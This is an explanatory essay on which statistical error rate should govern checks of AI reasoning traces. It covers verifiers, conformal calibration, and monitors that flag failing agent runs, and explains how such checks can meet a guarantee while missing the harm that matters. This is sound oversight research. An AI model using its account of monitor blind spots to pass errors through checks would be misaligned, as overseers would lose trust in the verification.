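# Which Error Rate Should Oversight of Multi-Step AI Reasoning Control?

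## Reasoning traces, verifiers and the error rates on offer

Large language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer it. The written sequence of claims that leads from the question to a conclusion is called a reasoning trace. Anyone who plans to act on the conclusion has a reason to check the trace first. The checker can be a person, a program or another model, and it either accepts or flags each claim, or the trace as a whole. Flagging means holding the claim or trace back for review.

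Every check of this kind makes mistakes in both directions, passing some wrong claims and stopping some sound ones. Statisticians know how to cap the rate of such mistakes in advance, at 5%, 10% or another level the user chooses. But "5%" can refer to several different quantities. An overseer might guarantee that a wrong claim rarely gets through, that a whole output rarely contains an error, or that only a small share of the accepted claims is false. A check can meet one of these guarantees and badly miss another on the same traces.

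### A trace about a vaccine fridge

A clinic asks a model whether its vaccine fridge will last through a 10-hour power cut on battery power. The model answers with eight claims:

1. The battery stores 12 kWh.
2. 90% of that is usable.
3. The fridge draws 0.8 kW.
4. So 10.8 kWh is usable (from 1 and 2).
5. The fridge needs 8 kWh (from 3).
6. Supply exceeds need (from 4 and 5).
7. Leave the vaccines in place (from 6).
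8. The fridge uses about 19 kWh a day (from 3).

The notes in parentheses form a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest directly on it. Claims 1 and 2 point to 4, claim 3 points to 5 and 8, claims 4 and 5 point to 6, and claim 6 points to 7. No path of arrows leads back to its start, since a claim cannot be part of its own support. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it rests on, directly or indirectly, so claim 7 has six ancestors (1 to 6) and claim 8 has one (3).

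Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) draw mathematical solutions in the same way in *DAG-MATH*. They distinguish source nodes, which come straight from the question, from sink nodes, where the arrows end in an answer. Claim 8, the daily consumption figure, is odd in this scheme because it leads to no other claim and isn't the answer. They reserve "perfect reasoning" for a trace made up only of the correct answer and its ancestors, so claim 8 would disqualify this trace even if every number in it were right. For someone deciding about vaccines, the claim is a harmless aside, but some of the error rates below count it and some don't.

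In practice, another model usually splits the model's text into claims and identifies which claims depend on which. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as an atomic proposition, does not specify exactly where one claim ends and the next begins, and uses a language model for both the splitting and the dependency graph. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models identify these dependencies. It defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which one can verify it. On grade-school word problems, the open model Llama 3.1 70B found 98% of the premises, and 81% of the steps it named as premises were in fact premises. On competition problems, the figures were 97% and 70%.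 Naming extra premises is a less serious error than missing some, because an extra premise gives the checker more to read, whereas a missing one can make a step impossible to verify.

The last component is the verifier, which scores how likely each claim is to be wrong. It may be a language model prompted to judge each claim, or a process reward model, which is trained to predict whether each step of a solution is right. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) also allows for cruder signals, such as the probability the reasoning model assigned to its own words, or a hand-written rule of thumb. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which a claim is flagged rather than accepted. Nearly all of what follows is about how to choose that threshold and what the choice achieves.

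### One wrong number, five false claims

Suppose the fridge actually draws 1.2 kW and the check accepted all eight claims. Running the fridge through the ten-hour power cut would take 12 kWh, but the battery can deliver only 10.8 kWh, so the fridge stops after nine hours. How many errors did the check let through?

The trace contains either one error or five, depending on how errors are counted. Only claim 3 contains a mistake of its own. The other claims follow if claim 3 is granted, since ten hours at 0.8 kW is 8 kWh, 10.8 is more than 8, and 24 hours at 0.8 kW is about 19 kWh. But claims 5, 6, 7 and 8 are also false. The fridge does not need 8 kWh, and the vaccines should not be left in place. A local error is a mistake made in the step itself, while an inherited error is a failure that a step takes over from a false ancestor.

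The literature has several names for this split. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish "native" errors from "accumulation" errors, which are steps that are logically valid but have at least one incorrect premise. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide errors into ungrounded steps (which misstate the information supplied), invalid steps (which are derived incorrectly) and propagated steps (which are derived correctly from an incorrect starting point). If the clinic had attached a manual giving 1.2 kW and the model had copied it as 0.8, claim 3 would be ungrounded in their sense.

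But the error could also be in the question, if the clinic itself typed "0.8 kW". You et al. divide a chain into base claims, which come with the task, and derived claims, which the model adds. They assume that someone has validated the base claims by other means, or has at least supplied a probability that each one is sound. If the 0.8 were marked as sound, a verifier built that way would rightly find nothing wrong with the trace, and the vaccines would still spoil.

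Whether to count one error or five depends on the convention, and some conventions fall in between. The annotation guide for *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, tells annotators to mark a later step wrong if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, support an intermediate conclusion or settle the answer. A step that only restates or organises earlier material counts as correct, even if it follows an error. Under that rule, claims 5, 6 and 7 are clearly wrong. Annotators could disagree about whether claim 8 restates earlier material or adds a new figure, so the total would be four or five errors.

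A claim can also be true by luck. If the true draw were 0.9 kW, the fridge would need 9 kWh and the battery would cover it. Claims 6 and 7 would then be true, although they rest on two false claims. Mukherjee and colleagues would still call them accumulation errors, but in this case the errors would not matter to a clinic that only cares about its vaccines.

Inherited errors also make verification harder. You et al. point out that a language model judging a whole chain at once may accept a step because it follows from an earlier step that was itself wrong. Their method checks the claims in order and judges each one using only earlier claims that have held up. It runs random trials, and the share of trials in which a claim is kept as a premise is proportional to how well its own premises support it. Each later claim's score is its average support over the trials. In the fridge trace, a verifier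 that gave claim 3 a low score would drop it in most trials, which would leave claim 5 without support. On very long synthetic chains, this method reached an F1 score of 90.3% (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real), 27.6 points ahead of the alternatives. But on PRMBench, a set of more natural solutions, a small model that judged the whole chain at once scored 0.675, against 0.636 for the stepwise method. Mukherjee et al. report accuracy gains of 6 to 16 percentage points from checking each step against only its own premises.

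### The error rates

$R$ is the number of claims in an output that the check accepts, and $V$ is the number of those that are false. Anyone counting must first decide whether $V$ includes inherited errors. The main measures are as follows.

- The false acceptance rate is the chance that a wrong claim passes: $\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim is wrong})$. Its counterpart is the false alarm rate, $\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{claim is sound})$, which one can equally define for whole traces.
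- The per-output error rate is the chance that an output keeps at least one false claim: $\Pr(V \ge 1)$. Statisticians call it the familywise error rate.
- The false discovery proportion, or FDP, is the share of accepted claims that are false in one given case: $V/\max(R,1)$. The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion zero when the check accepts nothing.
- The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the average of that proportion over repeated cases: $E[\mathrm{FDP}]$.
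- The false discovery exceedance, or FDX, is the chance that the proportion goes above a chosen limit $\gamma$: $\Pr(\mathrm{FDP} > \gamma)$.
- The conclusion error rate is $\Pr(\text{some claim in } A(c) \text{ is false})$, where $c$ is the claim someone acts on and $A(c)$ consists of $c$ and all its ancestors.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR as an error rate to control for researchers who test many hypotheses at once and can tolerate a few false findings. The exceedance (FDX) goes back to *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005), which also relaxed the familywise rate to the chance of $k$ or more false findings. *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2018) compared the FDR and the FDX as summaries of the distribution of the false discovery proportion,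 with the FDR describing its mean and the FDX its upper tail.

For the single fridge trace, with everything accepted and a limit of $\gamma = 0.2$, the counts come out like this:

| | Local errors only | Inherited errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that passed | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| False discovery proportion | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Proportion above 0.2? | no | yes |
| Output contains an error? | yes | yes |
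| Conclusion or an ancestor false? | yes | yes |

The bottom two rows are the same however one counts errors, but the proportion changes a great deal. It also depends on how the splitter divides the text. If claims 4, 5 and 6 were combined into one ("10.8 kWh is usable and 8 is needed, so supply exceeds need"), the trace would have six claims, and the proportion would be 1/6 for local errors or 4/6 with inherited ones. A target for the FDR therefore means little without set rules for both splitting and labelling, a problem that the per-output rate mostly avoids.

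A single trace gives only proportions and yes-or-no answers, while the rates are defined over many cases. The University of Helsinki course notes *HDS2 FDR* make the same distinction, using FDP for the proportion in one realisation of the data and FDR for the behaviour of that proportion over many possible data sets. Suppose 100 clinics ask the same sort of question and the check accepts all eight claims each time. Ten of the traces have the wrong power draw, and the other 90 have no errors. The per-output error rate is 10%. The FDR is the average of 1/8 for each of the ten faulty traces and zero for the rest, which is 1.25%, or 6.25% if inherited errors count. The FDX at a limit of 0.2 is zero on the local count and 10% on the inherited one. The conclusion error rate is 10%, since the recommendation depends on claim 3. If the ten faulty traces had gone wrong only in the arithmetic of claim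 8, the conclusion error rate would have been zero and the per-output rate still 10%.

In all these versions the FDR stays at or below the per-output rate, and that holds in general. The argument, from Benjamini and Hochberg, takes two lines. In any single case, either $V = 0$, and then the proportion is 0, or $V \ge 1$, and then the proportion is at most 1 because $V$ cannot exceed $R$. So the proportion never exceeds the indicator that equals 1 when the output has an error and 0 when it doesn't:

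$$\mathrm{FDP} \le \mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\}, \quad\text{and on taking averages}\quad \mathrm{FDR} \le \Pr(V \ge 1).$$

The per-output rate and the FDR are equal when every output that contains a false claim contains only false claims, for example when all the claims under test are false. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, often much smaller, and the gap widens as more true claims share an output with the false one. Any method that caps the per-output rate at 5% therefore also caps the FDR at 5%, but capping the FDR doesn't cap the per-output rate at the same level. An FDR of 5% can come from 5 outputs in 100 that are entirely false, or from 40 in 100 that each have one false claim in eight. The per-output rate is 5% in the first case and 40% in the second. The FDX also differs between the two cases, but with a limit of 0.2 it is higher in the first, at 5%, and zero in the second.

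### Wrong claims that pass, and passed claims that are wrong

The false acceptance rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count wrong claims that pass. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that pass, while the false discovery rate is the share of passed claims that are wrong, which depends on how many claims were wrong to begin with.

Suppose a verifier passes 5% of wrong claims and 90% of sound ones. If it checks 1,000 claims and 100 are wrong, it passes 5 wrong claims and 810 sound ones, so about 0.6% of the claims it accepts are false. In a much harder domain where 800 of 1,000 claims are wrong, it passes 40 wrong claims and 180 sound ones, so about 18% of the claims it accepts are false, even though its false acceptance rate is still 5%. If all 1,000 claims are wrong, it passes 50, and every claim it accepts is false.

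The opposite confusion can also occur. A check that accepts every claim has a false acceptance rate of 100%, the worst possible, but if the model is wrong in one claim out of a hundred, only 1% of the accepted claims will be false. A low share of false claims among those accepted may therefore be due to the model rather than the check.

The conclusion error rate also depends on what we divide by. Suppose a check covers 100 questions and accepts the conclusion in 20 of them, and 5 of those 20 rest on something false. The error rate is then 5% of all questions, but 25% of accepted conclusions. The definition above refers to the claims people act on, which are the accepted ones, so the figure is 25%. This rate is more relevant to the clinic, but harder to guarantee. Benjamini and Hochberg considered the average share of false findings among only those cases with at least one finding. They showed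 that no procedure can control it in general, because if every hypothesis tested is false, any finding is false too, however strict the test. Similarly, without some knowledge of how often the model is right, a verifier can limit how often bad conclusions get through, but not what fraction of the accepted conclusions are bad.

### Null hypotheses and p-values, in two directions

Much of the machinery for controlling these rates comes from hypothesis testing, and some of its vocabulary is a trap here. A null hypothesis is the statement that a tester presumes true until the evidence makes it hard to maintain. A p-value measures how hard. It is the probability, supposing the null is true, of getting evidence at least as strong against it as the evidence at hand. What makes p-values useful is a property that Lehmann and Romano state in one line: when the null is true, $\Pr(p \le u) \le u$ for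 every $u$ between 0 and 1. A tester who rejects the null whenever $p \le 0.05$ will therefore reject a true null at most 5% of the time. (The p-value is not the probability that the null is true. For that one would again need to know how many nulls were true to begin with.)

An overseer who wants to certify claims would naturally take "this claim is wrong" as the null hypothesis, and accept a claim only when there is enough evidence to reject that null. Benjamini and Hochberg call a rejected null a discovery, so here a discovery is an accepted claim and a false discovery is an accepted claim that is wrong.

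Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, work in this direction. They want to pick out, from a batch of model outputs such as draft radiology reports, the ones a doctor can use as they stand. Their null for each output is that its quality falls short of a set standard, and they compute a p-value by comparing the output with past cases of known quality. Suppose a clinic has 99 past recommendations like claim 7, of which experts found 30 to be wrong, and suppose the verifier gives the new recommendation a soundness score of 0.93. Three of the 30 wrong ones scored that high or higher. Then

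$$p = \frac{1 + 3}{99 + 1} = 0.04.$$

The extra 1 on the top and bottom stands for the new case. Gui and colleagues divide by all the past cases, not only the wrong ones, so their p-value guarantees that at most 5% of all recommendations are both wrong and have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Dividing by the wrong cases alone would give $4/31$, about 0.13. This stricter version limits the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that pass.

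The two hypotheses swap roles when the aim is to raise alarms. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) monitor AI agents as they work, so that a run heading for a wrong answer can be stopped early. Their null hypothesis is that the final output will be correct. Rejecting it raises an alarm, so a false rejection is an alarm about a run that would have succeeded. They control the false alarm rate, which they abbreviate FAR. The same abbreviation can stand for "false acceptance rate", which is roughly the opposite error. They note in a footnote that a user who prefers to limit missed detections can swap the hypotheses and use the same techniques.

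A guarantee covers only one kind of mistake. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a rule that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero. A rule could therefore meet a 5% cap on false alarms and still pass the fridge trace every time, because the cap applies only to good traces and the fridge trace is a bad one. A certifier can likewise meet its guarantee by accepting nothing.

The meaning of "false discovery" depends on the null hypothesis. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) covers outlier detection, where the null is that a case is ordinary and a false discovery is an ordinary case flagged as an outlier. It also covers drug screening, where the selected items are the promising compounds. A false discovery rate of 10% on a product sheet could mean that a tenth of the alarms are needless or that a tenth of the accepted claims are false,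 and readers can only tell which by finding out what the null was.

### Choosing the threshold from past cases

A verifier's risk scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.1 need not mean a 10% chance of error. Conformal prediction, a family of methods, gets around this by calibrating on past cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that it needs no assumptions about the model that produces the scores. With a poor model, the guarantee is still valid but less useful.

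The basic recipe, for a per-output error rate of 10%, goes as follows. Collect 99 past traces, have experts mark every false claim in them, and have the verifier score every claim for risk. For any threshold, accept the claims whose risk is no higher than the threshold, and say that a trace fails if at least one of its false claims gets in. A looser threshold accepts more claims, so the number of failures can only grow. Perhaps 4 of the 99 traces fail at a threshold of 0.05, 9 fail at 0.10, and 13 fail at 0.15. Now take the loosest threshold at which at most 9 fail, here 0.10, and use it on the next trace. The chance that this next trace fails is at most

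$$\frac{9 + 1}{99 + 1} = 0.10.$$

Cheung and colleagues use this rule in the general form $(1 + \text{failures})/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $n$ is the number of calibration traces and $\alpha$ is the target. They apply it to the start of a trace, up to the first claim that scores above the threshold.

To prove this, suppose we know the errors in all 100 traces, the 99 old ones and the new one. Let $\lambda^*$ be the loosest threshold at which at most 10 of the 100 fail. The threshold in use allows at most 9 failures among the old traces, and so at most 10 among all 100, which means it cannot be looser than $\lambda^*$. If the new trace fails at the threshold in use, it also fails at $\lambda^*$, because loosening the threshold never turns a failure into a success. The new trace is then one of at most 10 that fail at $\lambda^*$. If it is no different in kind from the others, the chance that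 it is among those 10 is at most 10 in 100. The added 1 in the formula allows for the new trace failing.

The one real assumption behind "no different in kind" is exchangeability, which means that the 100 traces were equally likely to have turned up in any order, so the new case could have been any one of the calibration cases. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy it, but it is a weaker condition than independence. Gui and colleagues give the example of drawing without replacement from a fixed pool, where each draw affects the next but every order is still equally likely. The condition applies to whole traces, not to the claims within them. Cheung and colleagues let the steps within a trace depend on each other in any way, which matters here because claims 5 to 8 of the fridge trace all depend on claim 3. For the clinic, exchangeability would hold if the 99 past questions came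 from the same mix of clinics, the same model answered them with the same prompt, and the same experts marked them by the same rules. It can fail if any of that changes.

The guarantee is relative to the experts' labels, so it matters whether those labels count inherited errors or only local ones. Suppose the fridge trace is one of the 99, and the verifier gave claim 3 a risk of 0.30 and claim 5 a risk of 0.04, since the multiplication in claim 5 is correct. The trace fails at thresholds of 0.30 and up if only local errors count, but at 0.04 and up if inherited errors count too. Enough traces like this would lower the calibrated threshold considerably, even with the same verifier. Judging claims one by one also means that, at a threshold of 0.10, the check would flag claim 3 but accept claim 5, whose only support is claim 3. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reject such outputs and require every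 remaining claim to follow from the question, known facts and the claims before it.

Small calibration sets limit what anyone can promise. Even with no failures at all the formula gives $1/(n+1)$, so a 10% target needs at least 9 traces, a 1% target at least 99, and with fewer the rule accepts nothing. And the 10% is an average over the luck of the calibration draw as well as over new cases. A particular clinic may have drawn an easy set of 99 and ended up with a threshold that fails 13% of the time from then on. Sadhuka and colleagues guard against this by asking for a second number, the confidence that the threshold is a good one. For 99 calibration traces, a 10% target and 90% confidence, their binomial formula allows 5 traces over the line instead of 9. (Their calibration traces are all successful ones, and going over the line is a false alarm, but the arithmetic is the same.)

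The proof assumed that loosening the threshold never undoes a failure, which holds for "the output contains an error" but not for the false discovery proportion. If a strict threshold accepts only claim 3, the proportion is 1. Loosening it to accept claims 1, 2 and 4 as well lowers the proportion to 1/4, and loosening it again to accept the rest raises it to 5/8. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends the recipe from yes-or-no failures to losses of any size, proves that the guarantee can fail by an arbitrarily large margin when losses can move both ways. Replacing each loss with a version that never falls as the threshold loosens fixes this, but the resulting method has little power unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

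## Working out which errors do harm

Which failures to count depends on what people do with the output, and the calibration recipe doesn't settle this. An overseer should therefore begin by writing down who will act on the output, which claims they will act on, and what harm a mistake will do. In the fridge case, a nurse acts on claim 7, the advice to leave the vaccines in place, and a mistake spoils the clinic's stock.

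A limit on the wrong error can hold and still be useless. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes such a case in software that sorts security alerts. The software attached a set of candidate labels to each alert, and calibration capped how often the set missed the true label. The cap held, but the harm to avoid was a wrong automated decision. The software made no wrong automated decisions at that setting, because every missed label belonged to an alert on which it was going to abstain anyway.

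### The 5% threshold for the vaccines

Suppose that moving the vaccines to another clinic costs 1 unit, in staff time and cool boxes, and that leaving them in a fridge that stops costs 20. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice to leave them is wrong. Leaving them costs $20p$ on average, while moving them costs 1 whatever happens. The clinic should therefore follow the advice only if

$$20p < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.05.$$

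The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A clinic whose stock is worth 200 would need $p$ below 0.5%.

By this standard the unchecked model isn't good enough. If 10 traces in 100 have the wrong power draw, 100 clinics that always follow the advice lose 200 units in total. They would lose only 100 if they ignored the model and always moved the vaccines. Suppose a check flags 8 of the 10 faulty traces and 9 of the 90 sound ones, and each clinic moves its vaccines if its trace is flagged. Then 83 clinics follow the advice and two of them lose their stock, while 17 clinics move theirs. The total loss is $2 \times 20 + 17 = 57$. About 2.4% of the accepted recommendations (2 in 83) are wrong.

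The 5% applies to accepted recommendations, not to all questions. The earlier check accepted 20 conclusions in 100 and got 5 of them wrong. Those errors are only 5% of all questions, but the 20 clinics lose 100 units of stock, when they would have lost 20 by moving it. A cap on the chance that a recommendation is both accepted and wrong therefore has to be 5% multiplied by the share of recommendations the check accepts, or 2.5% if it accepts half.

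If the ten faulty traces are wrong only in claim 8, the daily consumption figure, no vaccines spoil, because nothing the nurse does depends on that figure. A check built to catch any false claim would still flag all ten traces, and ten clinics would move their vaccines unnecessarily. A count of local errors gives an error in claim 8 the same weight as one in claim 3, even though an error in claim 3 leads to the loss of the whole stock.

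### Six patterns of harm

A loss is a number that measures how bad one outcome is, and it links error rates to the harm that errors do. *Power-enhanced multiple decision functions controlling family-wise error and false discovery rates* (2009) gives two examples. If the loss is 1 for any output with at least one false discovery and 0 otherwise, its average is the familywise rate, and if the loss is the false discovery proportion, its average is the FDR. The table extends this to six common situations, with $C$ for the harm done by a mistake and $V$ and $R$ as before.

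| What happens to the output | Loss | Rate to limit |
|---|---|---|
| One action rests on one accepted conclusion $c$ | $C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{a claim in } A(c) \text{ is false}\}$ | Conclusion error rate |
| People use the claims separately and the harms add up | $C \cdot V$ | Expected number of false acceptances, $E[V]$ |
| People check the accepted claims before using them | $C \cdot V/\max(R,1)$ | FDR |
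| Harm begins beyond a tolerated share $\gamma$ | $C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{V/\max(R,1) > \gamma\}$ | FDX |
| Further reasoning builds on the retained claims | $C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\}$ | Per-output error rate |
| Flagging sound work is itself costly | $C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{sound work gets a flag}\}$ | False alarm rate |

The fridge decision belongs in the top row. Its conclusion error rate is slightly higher than its rate of harm, because it also counts cases where the fridge draws 0.9 kW and the battery copes anyway. Keeping the conclusion error rate below a limit therefore keeps the rate of harm below that limit too.

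Benjamini and Hochberg describe much the same situation. They write that familywise control matters when a conclusion drawn from several inferences is likely to be wrong if any one of them is. Their example is a trial comparing several new treatments with a standard one, after which doctors choose one of the treatments that did better. For the clinic, those inferences are claims 1 to 7, and claim 8 is excluded. Lehmann and Romano say that which tests to treat as one family depends on the situation. On that view, the conclusion error rate is a familywise rate for a family that contains only the claims the action depends on.

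Benjamini and Hochberg also give a counterexample. A trial may compare a treatment with a control on many aspects of health, and the treatment can be better overall even if one of the apparent improvements is false. Likewise, if the model's trace had given three independent reasons to leave the vaccines in place, one bad reason wouldn't invalidate the advice, and a rate that counts every ancestor would be too strict.

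**Separate uses.** If the model reads the expiry dates off 200 vaccine boxes and each wrong date wastes one dose, the average harm is the price of a dose times the expected number of errors, $E[V]$, however the errors cluster. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*, trace both this rate and the familywise rate to the statistician John Tukey in 1953. The two rates are nearly equal when both are small, but a limit on $E[V]$ can exceed 1. Gordon and colleagues give the example of 0.6 expected false positives among 40,000 hypotheses, which is a demanding standard even though it sounds worthless as a familywise guarantee, where it ensures only a 40% chance of no false positives.

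They also tested how much the choice of rate changes the results by simulating 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two groups. They tuned a procedure of each type until both had the same actual FDR. When the genes were independent, the two procedures picked the same number of genes in 425 of 500 runs. With moderate correlation, this fell to 331 runs. The FDR procedure picked more genes in only 24 of the other runs, but often many more. Errors in a trace also tend to be correlated, as claims 5 to 8 are through claim 3. Where harms add up, an occasional very long list of accepted claims is a reason to prefer a limit on the count.

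**Lists that people check.** Benjamini and Hochberg argue for the FDR on the grounds that the number of errors matters, but each error does less damage when there are more discoveries. One of their examples is screening chemicals for drug development, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory tests that follow. The formula in the table fits this case exactly if the number of checks is fixed. If a pharmacist checks ten accepted claims picked at random from a longer list, an average of $10V/R$ of them will be false. In *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) call familywise control overly strict for studies that generate hypotheses, and say that the FDR guarantees nothing about any specific finding. The US drug regulator, the FDA, makes a similar distinction for clinical trials. According to a summary of its guidance, exploratory endpoints need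 no adjustment for multiple testing because they generally don't support definitive conclusions.

All of this depends on somebody doing the follow-up. If the pharmacist is away and the staff use the list as it stands, the harms add up, so the number of false claims, $V$, is what matters. Padding the list with easy truths lowers $V/R$ but doesn't change $V$.

An insurer might honour a clinic's stock record unless more than 10% of its lines are wrong. An FDR of 5% gives little protection here, because almost half of all records could have just over 10% of their lines wrong if the rest had none. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) recommends the FDX for cases like this, where the false proportion varies a lot. An FDX limit lets the insurer say how likely a single record is to stay within the tolerated share. *A sufficient criterion for control of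 generalised error rates in multiple testing* (2013) credits Romano and Wolf with the point that an FDR limit does not support such a statement. One could instead tolerate a fixed number of errors, but Lehmann and Romano observe that the number people will tolerate often grows with the length of the list.

**Premises for further reasoning.** Suppose a second model plans the clinic's evening from the claims the check retains. One false premise may affect everything downstream, and a second adds little, so the loss jumps to $C$ at the first error and stays there. Claim 8 counts here because the second model might use it to order fuel for a generator. Errors the check removes don't count, but an error it retains may also make later repair harder. Similarly, Goeman and Solari (2011) argue in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* that exploratory work can allow some false positives because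 later experiments should catch them, but confirmatory work has to be strict because it comes last in the research cycle. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) gives the example of trials with several doses or endpoints, where a false positive could harm patients.

**Flags on sound traces.** Flagging a sound trace can do harm because a flag usually makes somebody act. Hemerik (2026) remarks in *Multiple Testing*, a textbook introduction, that failing to reject a null hypothesis is in a sense no error, because the tester then makes no claim. That is fair for a scientist who stays silent. In the fridge example, though, the check flagged 10% of the 90 sound traces, and those nine needless moves account for 9 of the 57 units. If the check stops an AI agent halfway through a task, the work done so far may be wasted. Even with a good verifier, these flags need their own limit because,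 as Sadhuka and colleagues point out, scores that match the real frequency of success don't guarantee anything about how many successful runs get flagged.

Many uses combine several patterns, and their losses can then be added. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* lists one such combination, the FDR plus its counterpart for missed discoveries. Overseers should choose the loss before they see the results. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) warns that researchers who find few significant results under familywise control are free to switch to the more lenient FDR. An overseer facing a long queue of flagged traces has the same temptation to switch error rates.

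### When the user picks the claims afterwards

Sometimes nobody knows beforehand which claims people will use. A reader may go through 40 accepted claims and use only the four surprising ones. A limit on the false discovery rate among the 40 doesn't carry over to the four, because picking a subset can raise the rate above the limit, as Goeman and Solari note. They propose that the user, rather than the method, choose the set of hypotheses, even after seeing the data. The method then returns an upper bound on the number of false discoveries in that set.

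The bound comes from an older technique called closed testing, which tests, for every combination of hypotheses, whether all the nulls in it could be true at once. A combination counts as rejected only if the tests reject it and every larger combination that contains it. The bound for the user's set is the size of the largest combination within it that the method did not reject. A bound can fail only if the test rejects the combination made up of all the true nulls. A 5% test does that at most 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the bounds for all possible sets hold at once, and the user can compare as many sets as they like before choosing one.

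Goeman and Solari try this on 16 possible side effects of a drug. The smallest p-value is 0.02, and no effect is significant under either familywise control or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. But a researcher might notice that three of the more suspicious effects concern the gut: diarrhoea (0.04), nausea and vomiting (0.04) and stomatitis (0.08). Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding up $-2\ln p$, gives 17.9 for these three, well above the critical value of 12.6. The larger combinations that include these three pass as well. So the researcher can be 95% confident that at least one of the three effects is real, but can't say which. With the same confidence, at least five of the ten effects with the smallest p-values are real.

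With "this claim is wrong" as the null, a reader could use the same method to conclude that at least three of four chosen claims are right. That is useful to someone who will check all four, but not to a nurse who needs to know about claim 7. Fisher's method also requires the p-values of the true nulls to be independent, which is unlikely when claims share an ancestor. Goeman and Solari mention a variant by Gerhard Hommel that works under any dependence. The full calculation also has to cover every combination of claims. Eight claims have only 255 combinations, but somewhere around 20 to 30 claims the calculation becomes impractical and one needs shortcuts.

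### Weighting claims by severity

When some false claims do more harm than others, one can build the difference into the error rate. Basu, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing*, start from a definition that Benjamini and Hochberg gave in 1997. Each claim $i$ has a weight $a_i$ for the severity of accepting it wrongly, and the weighted FDR is the average of

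$$\frac{\text{total weight of the accepted claims that are false}}{\text{total weight of the accepted claims}},$$

again counted as zero if the check accepts nothing. In studies of brain images or maps, for instance, the weight can be the size of a region, so that a large false region counts for more than a small one.

In the fridge trace, claim 8 could have a weight of 0.1 and the other claims a weight of 1. If the check accepts everything, a local error in claim 8 then gives a weighted proportion of $0.1/7.1$, about 1.4%, and one in claim 3 gives $1/7.1$, about 14%. Without weights, both are 12.5%. The weights rank the two errors correctly, but 14% is still an odd measure of an error that loses the whole stock. The weighted proportion treats harms as additive, whereas claim 3 does harm through the claims that rest on it. Capturing that would require counting inherited errors and putting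 all the weight on claim 7. The weighted proportion would then be 1 when the check accepts bad advice and 0 otherwise, which matches the clinic's loss.

Severity also changes which claims to accept first. Basu and colleagues add a second weight, $b_i$, for the gain from accepting a true claim, and look for the rule that gains the most while keeping the weighted FDR at or below $\alpha$. If claim $i$ has probability $r_i$ of being false, the best rule accepts every claim with $r_i \le \alpha$. It then accepts riskier ones in order of

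$$\frac{b_i(1 - r_i)}{a_i(r_i - \alpha)}$$

until it has used up the error allowance. This works like packing a knapsack, with the expected gain on top and the space it takes up below. Suppose two claims offer equal gains. One has a 10% risk and severity 1, and the other has a 7% risk and severity 5. At a limit of 5% their ratios are 18 and 9.3, so the riskier but less serious claim goes first. At a limit of 6.5% the ratios are about 26 and 37, and the order flips. No single ranking of claims is best for every limit.

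The word "weighted" has other meanings in the literature. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) warns against confusing the weighted FDR with the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. That procedure adjusts the p-values to favour hypotheses that look promising beforehand, but it still controls the ordinary FDR. A method described as "weighted" therefore doesn't necessarily count severe errors more heavily.

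### Why not simply minimise the expected loss?

A decision theorist might object that if losses are what matter, we should compute the expected loss of each option and choose the one with the lowest, rather than control an error rate. The clinic's 5% threshold, for example, came from two losses and one probability, without any error rate.

The objection is serious because an error rate averages over cases that may call for different actions. Suppose a check accepts 100 recommendations, 90 with a 1% risk of being wrong and 10 with a 30% risk. The average risk is 3.9%, which is below 5%, and the expected loss from following all 100 is 78 units. Clinics that looked at their own risk would move the vaccines in the ten high-risk cases. They would lose 10 units on the moves and an expected 18 on the other 90 cases, for a total of 28.

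Economists have also questioned the usual reasons for controlling error rates. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that running more tests doesn't in itself justify a stricter standard for each one. More tests do raise the chance of at least one error, but they compare this to the truism that people who make more decisions make more mistakes. In their model, a regulator sets the standard of proof and a company decides whether to run a trial. If testing extra hypotheses costs the company nothing, it can profit from false positives alone, so the standard has to tighten as hypotheses are added. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no tightening is needed. Using data on drug trials, they find that a 5% level for one hypothesis should fall to 3.2% for two and never below 1.4%, whereas a standard familywise correction falls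 to 2.5% for two and approaches zero as more are added. For AI oversight, this suggests that the case for a strict per-output limit is stronger when whoever submits the trace gains from getting errors through.

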